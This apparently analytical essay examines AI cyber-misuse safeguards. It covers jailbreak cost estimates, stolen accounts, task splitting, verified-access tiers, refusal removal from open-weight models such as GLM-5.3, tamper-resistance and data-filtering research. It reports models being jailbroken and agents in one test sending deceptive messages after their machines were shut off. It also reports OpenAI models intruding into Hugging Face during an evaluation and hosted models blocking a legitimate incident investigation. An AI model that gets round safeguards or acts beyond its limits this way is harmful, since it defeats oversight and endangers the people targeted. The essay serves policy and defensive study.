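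In an independent test from July, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Without its classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak attempts and about 10% of those for severe biological risks. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is loose, but most of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection evidently came from outside its weights.

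FAR.AI also broke the safeguards of the other two models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of breaking each of the four models varied by more than a factor of 100, which would put the cheapest at about $140 or less. An adversary who finds Anthropic's safeguards too expensive to break can therefore try another vendor, if a somewhat weaker model will do.

A $14,000 floor doesn't mean that nobody can break the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called the safeguards for this family the company's most robust yet, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also reports that an alleged jailbreak for a narrow set of cyber requests led the US government to shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch. The shutdown can't have lasted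 long, because FAR.AI published its test of Fable 5 in July. Anthropic itself judged that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had similar success with GPT-5.5, the previous generation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent, the setting that matters for someone with a custom harness.

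In older measurements from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the newer of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of malicious request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes this improvement to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers around the model, rather than to more capable models. In the talk's example, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms.

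OpenAI's two-stage check first tests whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, so a request for help with fraud may never reach the second stage. An operator making such a request mainly faces the model's trained refusals and the risk of losing the account.

An attacker who spends the time and money to find a universal jailbreak can use it many times or share it, though heavy use gives the vendor more chances to notice and fix the problem. OpenAI keeps a team on call around the clock for this. The time and money needed should deter a hobbyist, but a government can easily spare five hours of an expert's time or $14,000.

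### Accounts, divided tasks and hidden purposes

An attacker who steals an account may not need a jailbreak, because the account comes with its owner's good record. Verified access makes theft more dangerous, since someone who takes over a defender's account also gets the defender's extra permissions. OpenAI includes this possibility in its threat model, and individuals must turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak's defensive tier. Fake accounts are less useful for advanced work, which requires proof of identity, but they let a banned customer return as an ordinary customer.

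Dividing a task into innocent-looking parts, as GTG-1002 did, is harder to prevent, because a vendor that blocked every such part would lose its customers. OpenAI acknowledges that a user can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. For higher-risk users, it has given its monitors access to more data so that they can detect patterns across conversations. This improves on judging each message separately, but it helps only after OpenAI has a reason to distrust the account, and only with the part of the task that is sent to OpenAI.

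Even with a complete record, a classifier may not be able to tell an honest tester from a criminal, because it can't check whether a network's owner agreed to a test, and neither can the model itself. Better accuracy wouldn't fix this, since any classifier that reads only the text has to treat identical text the same way, whoever sent it.

Vendors can block both attackers and defenders, or they can find out who is asking. In the summer of 2026, the first approach affected Hugging Face as a defender.

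### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

In the July attack on Hugging Face, the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's own AI-based monitoring first flagged the attack.

The security team then wanted AI agents to rebuild the timeline of the attack and identify the stolen credentials, because the log held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. It first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of the attacker's real commands and exploit code. Hugging Face explains that the safeguards can't distinguish a person responding to an attack from the attacker.

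The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, which kept the attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it inside Hugging Face. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

Hugging Face didn't name the models that had failed. Fortune (2026) describes an unnamed model from a leading American company. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, another DeepLearning.AI article, identifies Claude Opus and Claude Fable. If the article is right, Fable's fallback didn't help the investigation, because Opus wouldn't do the work either.

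When Hugging Face published its statement, it didn't know which model had powered the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation. OpenAI later ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. This is the company's own claim, and it had a strong interest in the claim being true. But the claim implies that the attacking agents ran without those safeguards, while the investigators had to use models with safeguards on.

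It's easy to read too much into this case. Hugging Face says it isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it told the vendors about its experience. It doesn't report how long the failed attempts took, and it finished the job with another model. But Hugging Face has excellent engineers and its own powerful computers, and a hospital or small company in the same position might have had no alternative ready.

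Still, the problem will recur, because evidence of an attack consists largely of material that cyber classifiers are built to flag. Attackers could easily exploit a rule that let this material through whenever a user claimed to be investigating an incident. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it.

OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review a paused task and continue it. But a task run through the API stops, so a programmer with a custom harness may lose hours of an agent's work to a false alarm.

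### Verified access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI relax the rules for defenders after checking who they are. Anthropic chooses which partners receive Mythos 5. OpenAI's Daybreak is larger, with thousands of participants by OpenAI's own count. Organisations apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity. Daybreak Blue is the tier for defensive work. Daybreak Red gives a smaller group advanced or unreleased models for simulating attacks.

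OpenAI measured how many requests two models completed with ordinary access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary → Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary → Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% → 90% | 2.4% → 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 8% → 66% | 7.4% → 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and fixing flaws. So verification removes most of the obstruction, at least in OpenAI's tests. But on a separate test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the tier stays within its purpose.

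These figures show much of what a verified customer can do, but they don't measure how reliably OpenAI verifies people. Judging that would require knowing how many impostors apply, how many get in, and how long an honest applicant waits. The waiting time matters in a case like Hugging Face's, where the team needed help within hours.

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced on the day of Astra's release, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. This addresses a weakness of verified access, which large companies with security departments are best placed to apply and pay for.

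The main change since October is a new model, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* (5 November) and trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set. OpenAI is offering it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, says that OpenAI added identity and account security requirements and increased monitoring for rule-breaking. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI says the model does better than Astra on most cyber tasks, even those that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI is thus moving towards Anthropic's arrangement, in which the strongest cyber capabilities are in a separate product for selected customers.

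Some evidence suggests that defenders get results. OpenAI officials said GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They also described work on 948 flaws in the core of Linux, but reports of that work differ. CyberScoop wrote that the model developed exploits for the flaws, while TechCrunch wrote that it prepared patches for potential issues. According to CyberScoop, the owners had received reports of all the flaws and fixed them.

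Evidence from outside OpenAI is more modest and easier to trust. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a joint report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions. The two organizations used several frontier models, including OpenAI models with Daybreak access, to review 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine, although they may have assessed the most convincing ones first. ENISA also found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six in a widely used system for network equipment. The developers have fixed all ten.

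This evidence shows that skilled people can do useful defensive work with the models, but not how much of that work required more than ordinary access, since OpenAI's public models can still review code. There is also no published count of stolen or misused verified accounts.

Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue is still too restrictive and puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, The Vanguard USA reports, citing TechCrunch. The complaint is strongest for work that Daybreak Blue blocks and an open-weight model can do well. It is weaker for the hardest tasks if hosted models are still far enough ahead that a restricted one finds more than an unrestricted open-weight model.

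If Hugging Face had been approved for verified access in advance, its team might have been able to analyse its logs with a hosted model. But the team would still have had to send the attacker's data and its own stolen credentials to another company during a break-in.

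## GLM-5.3: an open-weight model in an open harness

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in because no vendor had to accept the requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, including an attacker, has the same freedom. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, is a useful case because its developer, Z.ai, considered it so good at hacking that it delayed releasing the weights. The weights became public in late August 2026, and the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, has shown about 410,000 downloads in a month.

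### What remains when the operator has the weights

When an operator runs GLM-5.3 on a private server, Z.ai can't see the requests and has no account to ban. It also can't fix the model remotely, because a corrected version would reach only the people who chose to download it.

The only safeguard left from the developer is the behaviour trained into the model, and people with the right skills can remove trained refusals from downloaded weights. Others can then use the altered copy without those skills. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single modification can reach many users this way. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, developed the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

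Even unmodified open-weight models often refuse very little. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a joint British and American government test, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 helped develop exploits and carry out attacks without refusing.

Harnesses for GLM-5.3 are also easy to find. Z.ai ran many of its own tests of the model in Claude Code, so Anthropic's harness works with a competitor's model. On DeepSWE, the benchmark of long programming tasks, Z.ai used mini-SWE-agent and reports a score of 66.9%, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

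### Shankar's test on his own accounts

In September 2026 Shrivu Shankar, who writes a Substack newsletter, had about 100 agents try to break into his online accounts. The agents ran for five hours in Codex CLI, using versions of GLM-5.3, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash that other people had modified to stop refusing requests.

The agents got into five accounts, three through flaws in Shankar's old hobby projects and demos, and two through guessed passwords. They also found his phone number and home address. They found no new flaws in other companies' software, and they did not get into his main email, his password manager or his bank.

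This was one person's informal test, and its limits are considerable:

- Shankar reports the results himself, and nobody has repeated the test.
- Three of the five accounts were on software he had written, often in a hurry. Most people have no such projects to attack.
- The agents made 16 attempts to trick him, all unsuccessful, but he knew they were coming.
- There was no comparison with a hosted model, an unmodified model or a human attacker.
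- The agents claimed six software flaws, and Shankar judged that three of them were unconvincing or had no real impact.

The test is better evidence that safeguards were missing than that the agents were skilled. Shankar thinks the agents are far worse than most human hackers. He worries more about their low price, because an attacker could afford to use them against every employee of a company to find the most vulnerable one. He spent $210 on computing, or about $40 per account, not counting his own time.

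Stopping the model also didn't stop everything it had started. After Shankar turned off the machines, he kept receiving deceptive messages that some agents had scheduled in advance.

### How far open-weight models trail

This adversary mainly gives up access to the strongest models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

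The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The gap was wider on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months. AISI has fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so these results don't show that a model could attack a well-protected company.

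Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index was 8 points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The newest cyber estimate is slightly less favourable to open models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on its cyber index in October, with a score that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. It is therefore level with the closed models of early 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April. AISI had warned that its own estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match those advances. The gap may have stopped narrowing, but it's hard to be sure because the two organisations use different tests.

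Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But its private results may exaggerate the gap, because private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions of open models.

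A lag in months also doesn't show what a model can't do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the government test of Kimi K3, which used 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws with their safeguards off. In Z.ai's own measurements, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, against 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

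But ordinary customers can't use the strongest closed models with their safeguards off, and Claude Fable 5 may pass a hacking request to Claude Opus 4.8. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, Z.ai reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 78.1% for Opus 4.8. Z.ai has an interest in that comparison, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Still, an attacker who switches from a restricted hosted model to an unrestricted open one may lose little or no capability.

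Epoch AI also has evidence that GLM-5.3 can do practical damage. It reported on 29 October that the model had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. They showed where the flaws were, so the model didn't need to discover them.

### The cost of running a large model

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, so it won't run on an ordinary laptop. The guide *GLM-5.3* from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, says the standard version fits on one server with eight H200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips for AI. Shankar paid $7 an hour for each GPU he rented. At that rate, eight would cost about $56 an hour, or roughly $1,300 a day. He used only two GPUs per model, so he presumably ran compressed versions.

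Smaller models need much less hardware. A developer's blog post, *a year to fix security*, estimates that the hardware to run one of Z.ai's Flash models at home costs about $5,000 to $15,000.

| Way of running the model | Approximate cost | Company that could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Through a shared service | Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written | The service, which processes every request |
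| On rented GPUs | $56 an hour for eight | The owner of the GPUs, which knows its customer but normally doesn't see the requests |
| On the operator's own machine | $5,000 to $15,000 for a Flash model, far more for GLM-5.3 | None |

Shared services are cheap partly because many customers use the same chips at once. At advertised prices, AISI's long attack simulation cost about $85 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

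Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models require so much computing power and expertise that most of the misuse risk comes from well-resourced attackers. This is true of someone who wants to retrain GLM-5.3 or run it continuously for months, but it is less convincing for short attacks, because Shankar rented what he needed for a weekend experiment and used models that others had already modified.

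### Hosting companies as a control point

A company that runs open-weight models for paying customers can, much like OpenAI or Anthropic, put classifiers in front of the model, check customers' identities and close accounts. Shankar wants regulators to require such companies to moderate use and stop serving models whose refusals have been removed. He compares this to the identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and prefers it to restricting access to the weights.

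His proposal would not have prevented his own experiment, because he rented GPUs and ran the models himself. He estimates that a shared service would have cost about a fifth as much, so by his figures the rule would only raise an attacker's bill from about $42 to $210. To do more, it would also have to cover companies that rent out GPUs. Those companies could identify customers and respond to complaints, but to detect misuse themselves they would have to inspect customers' private work, which many honest customers rent their own machines to avoid.

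GLM-5.3's licence contains a narrower rule for hosts. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, explains that a business selling access to the model must pass a security review by Z.ai if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion a year. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The clause could lead the largest cloud companies to add safeguards, but it exempts smaller hosts, and a criminal who downloads the weights can ignore it. GLM-5.3 Flash has a standard open-source licence without the clause. On 2 September it had almost five times as many downloads as the full model.

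Governments haven't settled on a rule either. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models' cyber risks reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

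Other companies can interfere with an attack without knowing which model is behind it. Shankar's agents relied heavily on free email and web-hosting services to send deceptive messages. Those services can block suspicious accounts, and any website can limit the number of password guesses.

### Delaying or withholding the weights

A developer has the most control before release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners had access, under the company's tiered programme for cyber work. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

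A two-week delay gives partners some time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. But large organisations can take much longer to install updates, and Epoch AI's Firefox result suggests that a published fix can help an attacker until users receive it. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as a longer period to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models get a few months to use them before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

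*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of release, tied to testable safety criteria, and argues that a developer should not release a model at all if it can't do so safely. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend more cautious thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer can't rely on controls after release. Both proposals are reasonable in principle, but it is hard to agree on a test for a model like GLM-5.3, whose ability to find flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders.

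The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one approach, judging a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This avoids blaming a new model for harm that people could do without it. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one released, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody judged as a whole. Competition makes this worse, because a company that withholds its weights achieves little if a rival publishes a similar model a month later.

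### Filtering the training data

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but doesn't add to its knowledge. Some researchers therefore filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns, so that an adversary who removes the refusals gets a model with less dangerous knowledge.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it weakened some other safeguards.

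Filtering could also let a developer make two versions of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered version of a closed model and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the missing material, though this retraining would still be quite expensive for an adversary. A developer of open weights could do something similar by publishing only the filtered version.

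Some biological models already rely on filtered training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, which works with genetic sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later improved some of its risky abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. Nobody knows how much the filtering helped, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

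The harness can partly undo this safeguard, because an agent with a search tool can look up what its model never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text containing the answer. A model without background knowledge might be worse at finding the right text and using it in a long project, much as human beginners search less well than experts. Researchers haven't established how large that disadvantage is.

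Filtering also seems less suited to hacking than to biology, because much of what a model needs to find security flaws is ordinary programming knowledge. GLM-5.3 gained its new cyber skill after pretraining. It has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says every improvement came from later training, which included practice at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai could have left out that practice, though some of the skill might have developed anyway as the model got better at programming.

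### Training models to resist tampering

Other methods are meant to make refusals hard to remove, but the results so far are poor. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. They adjusted each attack to the model, as a serious adversary would, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

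At least one attack worked on each of the 21 models, including five versions of a Llama model with special defences. Each model's highest score was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how fully a model complies with harmful requests.

Hossain and colleagues write that developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. Most of the models in the study were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though it also includes tests on models with 32 and 70 billion.

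The most promising new result combines tamper resistance with filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the training data, then periodically pushes the model away from predicting text on the unwanted subject while it is still learning everything else. Glarou and Jaggi tested this on medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous material. To recover an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers, an adversary needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone.

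A factor of 20 could be enough to stop an attacker with a small budget. But the model had only 1 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 has about 750 times as many. The method also has to be part of the original training, so it can't protect models that people have already downloaded.

### The case for releasing weights

Many people who study these risks depend on open weights. Hossain and colleagues could test 21 models because the weights were available, and AISI has a team whose safety research needs the same access. Researchers often can't study how a model works internally through a vendor's API. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model without asking permission.

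Tse and colleagues add other benefits. A hospital can keep patients' data on its own computers, and a university can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Open weights also prevent a few companies from deciding who may use advanced AI. When a business builds on an open-weight model, no vendor can change or withdraw that model.

The claim that these models help defenders is the most disputed. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 to defenders, and that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily the model could be misused.

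Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted alongside him by The Next Web, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware group can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

Delangue's argument is stronger for shared software than for individual organisations. Few hospitals could run their own model in an emergency, as Hugging Face did. But if a model helps the maintainers of a widely used program fix a flaw, the fix benefits every hospital that installs the update, whether or not it can run a model. Z.ai has started a programme that scans open-source projects on behalf of their maintainers, although it could offer the same service without releasing the weights.
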